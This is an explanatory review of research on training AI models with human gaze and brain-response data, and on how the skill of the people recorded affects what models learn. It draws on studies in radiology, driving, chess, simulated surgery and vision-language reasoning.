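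The second reason is that a nodule is visible in the image, so someone who has seen five examples can search for similar spots and will look at many real nodules. A new driver may not think to look where a van could be hiding a pedestrian. Experience might matter more for latent hazards than for nodules, or new drivers might do as well as experienced ones once someone tells them to look for hiding places. Researchers could test this by showing learners the gaze of an experienced driver, a new driver given that instruction, or a new driver not given it, and measuring how well the learners avoid a pedestrian who steps out.

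### Hints and lasting skill

The X-ray students saw another person's gaze on the same image they were about to judge, so the gaze worked as a hint. Litchfield and colleagues did not test whether the students later searched new X-rays better without help. A developer needs something like that lasting benefit, because a trained system has to work on scenes for which nobody has recorded gaze.

Two trials in medical education tested this question. In one, *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024), 78 students practised finding nodules on 16 X-rays. After each X-ray, a third of the students saw every area they had looked at, a third saw only the areas they had looked at for at least a second, and the rest saw no gaze display. Neither display improved performance on ten further X-rays without feedback. Students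 who searched more of the image did no better than those who searched less. Because the students saw their own gaze, the trial does not test whether seeing an expert's would have taught them more.

*EYE-ECG* (Scherff, Kääb and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing an expert's eye movements helps students read electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity. It randomly assigned 91 medical students to an online ECG course with or without a nine-minute video, which showed a cardiologist's eye movements on 15 ECGs while the cardiologist explained them. Both groups improved. The video group improved by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more, depending on the scoring method, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Scherff and colleagues consider this promising for such a short video in a session of up to five hours. But because the video included an explanation,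 even a clear benefit would not have shown that the eye movements were responsible. The paper also cites an experiment in which training made students search X-rays more systematically without making their diagnoses more accurate.

Programmers have shown the same pattern. In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded five expert Java programmers reading a program with many files and built a tool that highlighted where they had looked. Forty novices then read the program, half of them with the tool, and the researchers analysed data from 19 in each group. The tool group followed paths through the files that were closer to the experts', with an average distance of 45 compared with 63 for the others (p = .021). They also opened fewer files. But when asked to make two small changes to the program, they scored 0.20 points on average, compared with 0.24 for the others, and did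 not finish significantly faster.

The tool group rated their own understanding at 5.1 out of 10 and the others rated theirs at 3.9, a difference just short of significance. If the difference is real, following the experts made novices feel they understood more without improving their performance. The similar task scores are only limited evidence that the tool doesn't help, because both groups scored very low, which left little room to detect an effect. The experts had also been reading to understand the program as a whole, while the novices had specific tasks such as changing the colour of a button. Eye movements helped radiographers only when they matched both the task and the image, so the experts' gaze may not have suited the novices' tasks. On a second program, without the tool, the two groups again scored about the same.

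*Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements* (Donovan, Manning and Crawford, 2008) describes the researchers' earlier experiment on wrist fractures, in which experts and second-year students performed worse after seeing where they had looked. Untrained people and first-year students improved slightly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lung nodules, the experts' performance did not change, while first-year students improved by 8.4%. Another group of first-year students, who took a second look without feedback, improved by 5.3%, which was not significant, so the feedback itself may have added only about 3 points. Each of these groups had five people.

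The decline may occur because experts have already considered and rejected many of the places they looked at, and seeing those places again leads them to change correct answers. Experienced radiographers in the Litchfield experiments did no worse after watching someone else's gaze, so the decline is not universal. The decline also concerns experts' use of their own gaze, so it is not evidence that a novice or a machine would be harmed by learning from experts' gaze.

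### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness, which is failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else, limits what better looking can achieve. Donovan and colleagues cite studies in which people missed about 30% of lung nodules but had looked at 60–70% of the ones they missed. Out of 100 nodules, people would miss about 30, including roughly 20 they had looked at. Perfect search would lead them to look at the other 10 but would not help them recognise the 20.

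A good defense of gaze data is that looking is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Kok and colleagues explain that people have to look directly at small, faint targets like nodules to perceive them. Places where people look for a long time are also more likely than others to contain an abnormality, including ones they go on to miss, so a radiologist's gaze may hold information that their report leaves out. But radiologists look longer at places where they miss abnormalities than at places where they find them. A gaze map built from viewing time would therefore give the most weight to places where the expert was unsure, which could be useful or misleading depending on what was there.

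The best-known example of expert blindness comes from an experiment by Drew and colleagues, whose abstract appears in MindBlog's *Think your radiologist gets it right* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search for nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty did not see the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. A system that copied their gaze would also look at the gorilla, even though looking there did not make the radiologists notice it.

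The gorilla experiment is a weaker argument against choosing experts than it first appears. The radiologists were looking for nodules, and ignoring irrelevant shapes is part of searching efficiently. Untrained people who searched the same scans also missed the gorilla, and they found far fewer nodules. The experiment is better evidence that a fixation does not prove someone understood what they looked at. It also matters when a task is broader than the instructions people received. For example, a hospital would want a radiologist who is looking for nodules to report a broken rib.

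Expert knowledge can also steer the eyes away from something useful. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position that they could win by a well-known sequence of moves or by a shorter, less familiar one. After finding the well-known sequence, the players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares from the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, players of similar strength found the shorter one.

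Here the players' knowledge directed their gaze, as the second causal story would predict, but it directed their gaze to the squares of the worse solution. A system trained on those recordings would learn to attend to the same squares. Replacing the experts with novices would be the wrong remedy, because the same researchers reported in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008) that the stronger the player, the less likely a familiar solution was to block a better one. A developer would do better to recruit still stronger players, or to leave out recordings in which the players settled for the worse solution. The second option is possible in chess because a computer can check which solution is shorter.

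## Whether a machine gains from attending as people do

Even if looking in the right places is part of what makes a driver good, a machine might gain nothing by copying a driver's gaze, because some human eye movements only make up for limits that a machine may not have. To find out whether gaze data helps, researchers have to train the same model with and without it and compare how well each version does the task. Training another version on gaze data paired with the wrong images also helps, because an extra training target can change a model's performance even when it contains no useful information.

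### Six ways to train on the same task

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, made both comparisons with vision-language models, which take in an image and a question and reply in text. They tracked people's eyes in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects or searching crowded pictures. They used 6,411 trials for training and held back 698.

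Their models learn to write out their reasoning in steps and give the image coordinates each step refers to. For example, a model might write that the blue line peaks in 2019 and give the position of the peak. The training objective described earlier instead acts on a model's internal attention.

A gaze recording shows where a person looked but not how they reasoned, so a large model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote the reasoning steps. In most conditions it received the image, the question and a list of the person's fixations, but not the correct answer. It wrote 25 attempts per trial, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to imitate the rest.

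To measure gaze alignment, Sarch and colleagues placed a smooth bump on the image at each point the model cited and added a faint uniform background. This gives a density q over the image. If u is the density of a completely uniform map and h₁ to h_N are the places where a person fixated,

alignment = (1/N) Σⱼ log₂(q(hⱼ) / u)

A score of 0 bits per fixation means the model's points predict human fixations no better than a uniform map. A score of 1 bit means the density at the human fixations is typically twice the uniform level. Comparing one half of the human fixations with the other half gives 1.97 bits, which is a rough ceiling. The score does not account for the order or duration of fixations.

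The table shows accuracy for the six conditions, averaged over six benchmarks. The last two columns show results after further training by reinforcement learning, which used no gaze data.

| Condition | How the training text treated gaze | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | The large model saw no fixations | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
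| Loose guide | It could skip fixations and cite other places | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Subset | It could skip fixations but not cite other places | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | It wrote a step for each fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Shuffled | It wrote a step for each fixation, using fixations from other trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | Not reported | Not reported |
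| Raw gaze | The text mixed fixation coordinates with what the person said aloud | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

The smaller model scored 55.5% before this training. Training on reasoning written without gaze raised that by 8.7 points, and using gaze as a loose guide added only another 1.1, so most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model. Gaze helped most in visual search, where it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 52.9%. This makes sense because knowing where to look is much of that task. On charts, using gaze as a loose guide did slightly worse than using no gaze.

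A gain of 1.1 points is too small to rely on yet. The reported margins of error come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. The researchers also tried two other base models, and in both the loose guide beat the subset, which beat the every-fixation condition. But they did not report a no-gaze version of those models. Shuffling the loose guide gave better evidence that the gaze itself matters, because accuracy fell to 63.4%, below both the real guide and no gaze.

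Requiring a step for every fixation removed nearly all the benefit of training. Accuracy was about the same whether the fixations came from the right trial (55.9%) or a different one (55.8%), although alignment was 1.04 bits with the right trial's fixations and only 0.01 bits with the other trial's. Gaze alignment is therefore a poor guide to performance. A developer who chose the model with the highest alignment after this first stage would have picked the every-fixation model, which was 9.4 points less accurate than the loose-guide model.

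Part of that gap may come from how the large model wrote the text. It worked in three stages for the every-fixation and subset conditions, but in one for the loose-guide and no-gaze conditions. Comparing the every-fixation and subset conditions avoids this problem because both used three stages, and in that comparison the freedom to skip fixations raised accuracy by 6.9 points.

### Why copying every fixation can hurt

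Suppose someone wants to know which of two lines on a chart was higher in 2019. They look at the legend to find the first line's colour, then at the line, then at the axis. They repeat these steps for the second line, then look back at the first line because they have forgotten its value, making seven fixations on four places in total.

The person looked repeatedly because they could not see the whole chart sharply at once or hold every value in memory. Sarch and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often look at something again instead of remembering it. A vision-language model receives the whole image at the start and can refer back to everything it has written, so it has less need to look again. Requiring it to write a step for each of the seven fixations gives it more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 2% chance of error, four steps would all be correct 92%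 of the time, and seven steps 87% of the time.

The trained models' behavior largely fits this explanation. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that re-examined something was 54.8 percentage points higher for the every-fixation model than for the original model. Sarch and colleagues report that re-examining often led to confusion and repeated loops.

Exact copying can also leave out evidence that a model needs. People notice some things without looking straight at them, so a list of their fixations may omit evidence that helped them answer. Unlike the subset condition, the loose guide could restore such evidence, and it scored 2.5 points higher.

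Human gaze may still help because these models can attach a feature to the wrong object or describe something that isn't in the image. Going through objects one at a time, as people do, might reduce such mistakes even in a system without a fovea.

### What remained after reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning stage, 95% of the reward was for a correct answer and 5% for the correct format. The loose-guide and no-gaze models both reached 68.8% accuracy, so the earlier lead disappeared.

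The no-gaze model's alignment with human gaze also rose, from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, although nothing in the reward encouraged this. Presumably people look at many of the places that are useful for answering, and a model rewarded for correct answers learns to cite those places too. If so, some resemblance to human gaze comes from learning the task, without any recordings of people.

The loose-guide model still cited appropriate places more often than the no-gaze model. Sarch and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, check one claim and its coordinates in each model's answer to each of 1,500 questions. The image supported the claim, and the point was on or near the right object, in 74.9% of the loose-guide model's outputs and 70.5% of the no-gaze model's. Two people who checked 100 outputs agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on 86% and 84% of them.

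The no-gaze model tended to settle on an answer early and then verify it, while the loose-guide model examined more of the image first. On this evidence, developers who only need correct answers have no reason to record gaze, but it may be worth recording for those who want people to check the reasoning, because the coordinates are more accurate. Still, a model can cite the right object without having relied on it. The researchers show internal attention falling near the cited places in a few examples, which are too few to establish that it usually does.

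### The people who supplied the gaze

The gaze data came from 58 paid, English-speaking participants with normal or corrected vision. Sarch and colleagues excluded people only when their eye-tracking data were particularly poor. They report no test of how well each person could read charts, count or search, and they pooled everyone's trials. The filter they describe removed wrong answers by the large model, not by participants, so a person who misread a chart could still have supplied the fixations for a training example.

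We therefore don't know whether gaze from better chart readers would have helped more. The answer probably depends on how closely training follows the gaze. If the model has to reproduce every fixation, it also learns a poor reader's wandering. If the gaze is only a loose guide, the large model can ignore the wandering, so the readers' skill should matter less and the large model's own ability to pick out what is relevant should matter more.

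The researchers also made the tasks easier than usual. Participants could zoom in where they were looking and mark things they had already counted, so they had less to remember. Without these aids, people would probably look back more often, and copying every fixation might do even more harm.

### Robots and misleading cues

Experiments with robot arms provide stronger evidence that gaze can improve performance. Pani and colleagues tested 18 tasks, such as placing a cup on a plate, and found that training with the operators' gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task. When they moved objects or added distractions, training with gaze raised the success rate from 40.3% to 50.3%.

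They also tested whether any attention target would have worked just as well, using the six tasks where they had varied the gaze term's weight.

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention everywhere | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze estimated by software | 67.2% |
| Operators' recorded gaze | 73.5% |

The benefit did not come just from adding a target, because targets without useful information made the robot worse. The software's estimates of gaze produced a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 14 for real gaze. The software was designed to estimate where people look in first-person video, so it had probably learned from other people's gaze. If so, about half the benefit was available without recording anyone operating this robot. The rest may depend on recording the operator's own gaze during the action. Pani and colleagues did not compare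 more and less skilled operators.

Gaze might be especially useful when the training data contain a misleading cue. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that learns to copy the driver's actions from camera images could learn to brake when it sees the dashboard light, and would then fail to brake for a red traffic light. A human driver watches the traffic light, so their gaze could show the model which light matters.

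Let s stand for the things that should determine the action, such as the traffic light, and t for misleading things, such as the dashboard light. A policy π is robust if someone could change t without changing what the policy does:

P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′))

Here o is the camera image, and "do" means setting s and t deliberately instead of observing them as they occur. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is robust if the person's gaze does not depend on t and the model's internal representation of the scene can be computed from that gaze alone.

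They acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly. Experts are sometimes distracted, and a model needs more information than gaze provides. A gaze map shows, for example, that the driver looked at the traffic light but not what colour it was. In practice, they keep the usual loss for copying actions and add a penalty for differences between the gaze map and the model's internal activity.

They tested the method on 15 Atari games, with and without a misleading cue, which was an indicator in the training images that showed the player's previous action. Compared with copying actions alone, gaze training raised scores by an average of 13.0% without the cue and 27.1% with it. We would expect a larger gain with the cue if gaze helped the model ignore it.

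In the game *DemonAttack*, the model trained with gaze scored higher than the model that only copied actions, both with and without the cue. But adding the cue still reduced the gaze-trained model's score by 61%, almost as much as the 64% drop for the other model.

In a driving simulator, gaze training improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new combinations of weather and lighting. The researchers trained only one model per method for this test, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain.

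Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose their experts by performance. They discarded driving recordings that included a collision or an unfinished route, and kept Atari games only if the player beat the best automated players. They also rejected an older set of Atari recordings because models trained on it performed badly, possibly because the players were not good enough. This is a sensible way to select demonstrations, but they did not train a model on gaze from the rejected recordings to see whether it was worse.

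The choice of people could matter a lot for this method, because it works only if they ignore the misleading cue. A learner who keeps glancing at the dashboard would draw the model's attention to the light it should ignore.

### From a braking car to a penalty

A developer can also use people's reactions to judge situations, without copying where they look. The research group behind *AEGIS* tried this with brain recordings in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Drivers in a virtual-reality simulator followed a car that travelled at up to 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and braked every four to seven seconds. The researchers told the drivers that another car was close behind, so that they would feel pressure to keep up.

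While the participants drove, 64 electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. Such recordings often show a positive peak, known as the P3, about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. The P3 was larger when the drivers had to brake themselves than when the simulator braked for them. Later peaks were also associated with later braking (p = .044).

The researchers then turned these responses into a training signal:

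1. They labelled each braking event as a high or low response, with a threshold of 1.7 microvolts that split the training examples evenly.
2. They trained a small network to predict the label from images of the road. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
3. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted the network's predicted probability of a high response from the car's reward at every moment.

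If p is that probability, the reward at each time step is

r = −p − 100 (if the car collides) − a small penalty (if it is almost stationary) + a reward for keeping a suitable gap

The car therefore loses 0.9 points per step in a scene with a 90% predicted chance of a high response, and 0.1 points per step in a calm scene with a 10% chance. About 111 steps in the first scene lose it as many points as a collision. The car learns to avoid scenes that would have startled or strained the drivers, and no one has to wear electrodes while it trains or drives.

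The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions. The researchers trained five models with each method and tested them in a simulated town not used for training. In the left-turn test, the car had to cross a stream of vehicles that would not give way.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the brain-response penalty | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |
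| Reinforcement learning with human preference ratings | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Copying human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |

The brain-response penalty had the highest average in both tests, but the spreads are wide. If they are standard deviations across the five models, the 13-point lead over preference ratings in emergency braking has a standard error of about 22 points and could easily be due to chance. The 12-point lead over plain reinforcement learning in left turns has a standard error of about 10. Two leads are clear: 63 points over plain reinforcement learning in emergency braking, with a standard error of about 16, and 28 points over copying human driving in left turns, with a standard error of about 5.

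Even these calculations need some caution. The paper reports 85 ± 43 for the share of the route completed in emergency braking. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 85 cannot have a standard deviation that large, so either this figure is wrong or the paper's ± values are not standard deviations.

### Whose surprise the car learns to avoid

Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 people with an average age of 25.6, then excluded 12 who got sick in virtual reality or did not engage enough with the task, leaving 20. Participants had held a licence for an average of 4.9 years (SD 3.9). *AEGIS* reports the same licence figures, so the two projects may have used some of the same drivers. On a questionnaire, participants averaged 4.1 out of 5 for skill at handling a car and 3.7 for safety skills.

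The drivers were young adults with moderate experience, and some had probably not been driving for long. The researchers told them to reach the destination as fast as possible while avoiding collisions. A driver in a hurry may be startled by different things than someone taking a child to school, so the instructions as well as the people affected which scenes the car learned to avoid.

Training on more skilled drivers might have made the car either more or less cautious. An experienced driver who expects the car ahead to brake may be less surprised when it does, so the response would be weaker and the penalty smaller. But an experienced driver might also respond more strongly because they recognise a danger that a new driver misses. The police drivers in an earlier section had more frequent skin responses to dangerous clips than civilians did, which fits a stronger response, though skin and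 brain responses need not change together. Zhuang and colleagues did not train separate cars on the responses of more and less skilled drivers, so their results don't show which effect skill would have.

They also did not test whether the penalty needs brain data. A penalty based on time to collision, calculated from the cars' speeds and the distance between the cars, might have worked as well. The simulator already supplied this number, and the researchers trained the driving network to predict it as a side task. They could also have shuffled the brain labels between events. If the car had improved just as much with shuffled labels, the brain responses could not have been the reason.

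The comparison with preference ratings involved different people as well as a different signal. Three people supplied the ratings by choosing between pairs of two-second clips, 2,000 times in all, while 20 people supplied the brain responses as they drove. If the brain-based car is better, that could be because more people contributed or because they were driving instead of watching.

The project also did not use brain recordings to detect attention that gaze misses. The researchers discarded events where the driver was not looking at the car ahead, so the network learned only from dangers that people were already looking at.

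### Who watched the clips

Many driving models learn from public collections of gaze data instead of new recordings. A developer who uses one of these collections also adopts the people recorded in it as the reference group, often without knowing much about how well they drive.

DR(eye)VE is one of the few collections of driver gaze data recorded on real roads. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes more than 500,000 video frames and reports that drivers share several patterns of attention. The recordings come from eight drivers, according to *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023), with only one person's gaze for each drive. To fill out the attention maps, DR(eye)VE pools each driver's gaze over one second. Pooling smooths the maps but cannot show where a second driver would have looked in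 the same scene.

Dangerous moments are rare on real roads, so researchers built other datasets by showing people videos. For BDD-A, which covers braking in busy areas, 45 people with more than a year of driving experience watched clips in a laboratory. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) explains that the researchers asked them to imagine they were driving instructors and to press a key whenever a learner would need a warning. At least four people watched each clip.

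When viewers with this task watched footage from DR(eye)VE, their gaze maps highlighted significantly more driving-related objects than the original drivers' did. The viewers had no car to steer, and the researchers had told them to look for danger. BDD-A may therefore be a better record of where danger lies than of where drivers look. It is also unclear whether people who imagine being instructors look where real instructors would, though the X-ray experiments described earlier suggest that clear instructions might make up for some missing experience. Researchers could show the same clips to qualified instructors and compare where the two groups look.

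DADA-2000 contains 2,000 accident videos from public websites. Twenty volunteers with at least three years' driving experience watched the videos while imagining that they were driving, and at least five of them viewed each clip (*DADA*, 2019). An earlier paper on the collection, *DADA-2000* (2019), calls drivers' attention "highly subjective" and lists driving experience, age and culture among the reasons. Averaging the attention of five viewers hides these differences and doesn't determine whose attention is best.

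People whose gaze is recorded can also miss a danger. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of collections of gaze recordings, describes a case in which viewers did not attend to an approaching vehicle that deserved attention. A model that matched those viewers perfectly would miss the vehicle too. According to the survey, data of this kind may be inadequate for training models on safety-critical attention.

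Eye trackers can also affect whose attention is recorded. *CoCAtt* (2021) recorded 11 drivers aged 19 to 28 and, because of the limits of its equipment, excluded anyone who wore glasses to drive.

W3DA, the dataset from *Where, What, Why* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), combines 69,980 frames selected from DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, DADA-2000 and a smaller on-road collection called LBW. About two-thirds of the frames come from the two laboratory collections, so most of the gaze data was recorded from people watching video. A model trained on all of W3DA learns from some people who were driving, some who imagined driving and some who imagined teaching.

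Zhou and colleagues also added a written reason for each area of attention, such as watching a cyclist to avoid a collision. A language model wrote the reasons after seeing the gaze map, and people the researchers call "human experts" corrected them, partly to make them consistent with traffic law. The reasons explain why a sensible driver might look at the cyclist, which may not be why the recorded person did.

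*FocusDrive* uses W3DA to train and test gaze prediction, but its route planner learns from a different kind of human judgement. Software proposed important objects in 13.1% of the training scenes, and one person reviewed the proposals and marked where the car should focus. The planner scored 88.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in words. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 91.1 and 90.2.

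The word-only version had no marks, so the gain could come from this person's judgement or just from linking the reasoning to places in the image. Vehicles made up 84% of the marked objects and pedestrians 3%. Someone more worried about pedestrians might have marked the gap behind a parked van instead of the car in front. The researchers plan to add more annotators to find out how far people agree.

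## What changes when a model learns from more or less skilled people

The gaze experiments on robots, cars and charts each used data from a single group of people, so they can't show whether imitating a more skilled group would have worked better. Testing that requires changing the people while keeping the task and model the same. A recent study of simulated surgery did this for gaze. Chess researchers have done it for moves, with far more data and a much better measure of skill.

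### Gaze in simulated surgery

Surgeons steer the da Vinci robot's instruments from a console and rely heavily on sight, because the robot conveys little sense of touch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-centric Design of Learning-based Surgical Gaze Perception Models in Multi-Task Simulation*, recorded people's gaze during four drills on the robot's training simulator: Sea Spikes, Ring Rollercoaster, knot tying and needle driving.

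The novices were 12 first-year medical students with less than an hour's experience of the robot. One did not finish the introductory training, which left 11. The skilled group was three members of the research team, none of them surgeons, who practised for several weeks until they had scored at least 95 on every drill three times in a row. Li and colleagues call these three "intermediates".

In the recorded sessions, the intermediates averaged 91.5 across the four drills. The students averaged 28.2 across three, since none of them completed the needle drill. Although the intermediates had earlier passed a demanding test, their knot-tying scores varied widely and averaged only 76.

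Everyone wore a headset with an eye tracker while operating. They later watched and rated other participants' attempts on video, while a second tracker recorded where they looked. This produced four training sets: intermediates operating, intermediates watching, students operating and students watching. Each operating set contains only that group's own attempts, while each watching set contains attempts by both groups.

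The researchers trained the same network on each set to predict a gaze map from a single video frame. (They also tried a second type of network, but its predictions were unstable.) The table shows the average correlation between the predicted maps and the intermediates' actual gaze maps, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Model trained on | Intermediates operating | Intermediates watching intermediates' videos | Intermediates watching students' videos |
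|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediates operating | 0.540 | 0.359 | 0.226 |
| Intermediates watching | 0.372 | 0.446 | 0.365 |
| Students operating | 0.425 | 0.314 | 0.270 |
| Students watching | 0.380 | 0.426 | 0.325 |

On videos of good performances, the model trained on students' viewing gaze predicted the intermediates' viewing gaze almost as well as the model trained on the intermediates' own (0.426 and 0.446). The gap was wider on videos of poor performances (0.325 and 0.365). Li and colleagues conclude that developers might collect viewing gaze cheaply from large numbers of non-experts, particularly if the videos show skilled work.

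In the first column of results, a model trained on students operating predicted where intermediates look while operating better (0.425) than one trained on intermediates watching (0.372). This suggests that activity mattered more than skill here, though the researchers do not make this point. The result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of students' operating gaze as poorly aligned with expert strategies. The amount of training data may be part of the explanation, because students supplied 89 operating recordings and intermediates only 21.

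The small differences are uncertain because the paper's table gives no margins of error and the test set had only eight recordings of intermediates operating. The researchers also divided the data by attempt, not by person. With three intermediates, the same people almost certainly appeared in both the training and the test data, so a model trained on them could benefit from learning their personal habits. The students' model had no such advantage, so the true gap between the two groups' viewing gaze could be even smaller than 0.02.

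A more important limitation for developers is that the study measured how closely gaze maps agreed, not whether the surgery succeeded. Nobody used the four kinds of gaze to train a robot to operate or a system to spot surgical errors. The chart-reading model whose attention best matched people's after the first stage of training was among the least accurate, so closely matching people's gaze in surgery might not produce better surgery.

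The study also had no expert group. In pilot testing, a fully qualified (attending) surgeon did not consistently beat the simulator score that defined the intermediates. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and real surgery. If they are right, the score measures skill at the simulator, and a developer who used it to select people could pass over the surgeon. The paper's discussion still calls the intermediates' viewing gaze "expert". Its results show that students' gaze can approximate that of people who practised on a simulator for several weeks, but not how well it would approximate a surgeon's.

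### Chess players of different strengths

A chess player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. On the usual scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the available game points. Because ratings come from results, a developer can choose people by skill without asking other players who is good.

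The original Maia chess models, though now dated, are a clear example of changing only the people a model learns from. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine copies of one network, each trained on 12 million games between players in a single rating band, from 1100 to 1199 for the lowest to 1900 to 1999 for the highest. The networks learned to predict the move a person would make, whether or not it was a good one.

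Each Maia model was most accurate for players at or slightly above the skill band it was trained on, predicting just over half of their moves. The model trained on the strongest band predicted only 46% of the weakest players' moves. The players' skill therefore changed what the models learned, but the models trained on the weakest and strongest bands still chose the same move in 65% of positions.

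When researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish, a leading chess program, could search, every weakened version still matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones. Novices therefore differ from experts in more than how far ahead they look.

Novices' mistakes also follow patterns. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, reports that when people made terrible blunders, the models predicted the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. A player usually has dozens of legal moves, so random blunders would be nearly impossible to predict this often. Many players at a given level evidently find the same bad moves tempting.

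### How an imitator can outplay its teachers

Other mistakes differ from player to player, and a model can partly cancel these out. In *Introducing Maia*, an announcement on the chess website Lichess, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say that each Maia plays above the level of the people it learned from. They compare the weakest model to a committee of 1100-rated players, which averages out individual mistakes but still makes many human ones.

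In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chess models can outplay the people they learn from. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included moves and results but not ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish. The first two reached about 1500, well above any player in their training data, while the third did not surpass the players it learned from.

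The first two managed this only when they strongly favoured their most likely move. An imitator that reproduces the players' habits exactly can't beat the best of them. Suppose that k players are equally represented in every position, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A perfect imitator learns the average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If each move has a value, the expected value of a model that imitates several players is the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best player's. The model learns the good moves, but it also repeats the players' blunders as often as they make them.

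A setting called temperature changes how often a model trained on players' moves chooses each one. Usually, a temperature τ raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of two bad moves 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model copies those proportions. At 0.1, it plays the best move about 90% of the time, because (0.4/0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 18. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always plays the move that was most popular among the players.

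In the model trained on games by chess players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the improvement probably comes from avoiding a few serious blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers' moves were less varied. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same may not be true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found less variety among the stronger players, although they could measure it only in positions that occurred often.

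### Votes and shared mistakes

Suppose people judge whether a street scene is dangerous, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If n is odd, the probability that a majority of n people is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If p is 60%, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority in a group of 25 is right about 85% of the time. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) reviews results of this kind, which philosophers use to argue that crowds can make better decisions than individuals.

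If novices are each right 60% of the time on a two-choice question and make independent errors, the majority vote of 17 novices is about as accurate as one expert who is right 80% of the time. A developer might reasonably prefer 25 novices to one expert if novices are much easier to recruit.

Now suppose one scene in five contains a latent hazard that all the novices overlook. In the other scenes, each novice is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. Each is still right 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong in every scene with a latent hazard.

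| Number of novices | All errors independent | Everyone misses the same hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 72% |
| 25 | 85% | 80% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 80% |

Five novices do slightly better in the second case, because voting works well in the scenes they understand. But adding more novices can never raise their accuracy above 80%, and the scenes they get wrong are the ones with hidden hazards. A developer looking at the average test score might not worry until the system met one of those scenes on the road.

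In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List make a related objection to assuming that jurors vote independently. Jurors often base their votes on the same evidence, so misleading evidence can mislead them all. Similarly, if twenty people watch the same driving clip and a lorry hides a cyclist from the camera, none of them can see the cyclist.

Majority voting can also fail with experienced drivers. It helps when most people are right, but makes things worse when only a minority notice a danger. In the simulator scenarios with a truck that could hide someone, the younger experienced drivers looked at the truck's edge 28% of the time. If they looked independently of one another, most of a group of five would look there about 14% of the time, and most of a group of 25 only about 1%.

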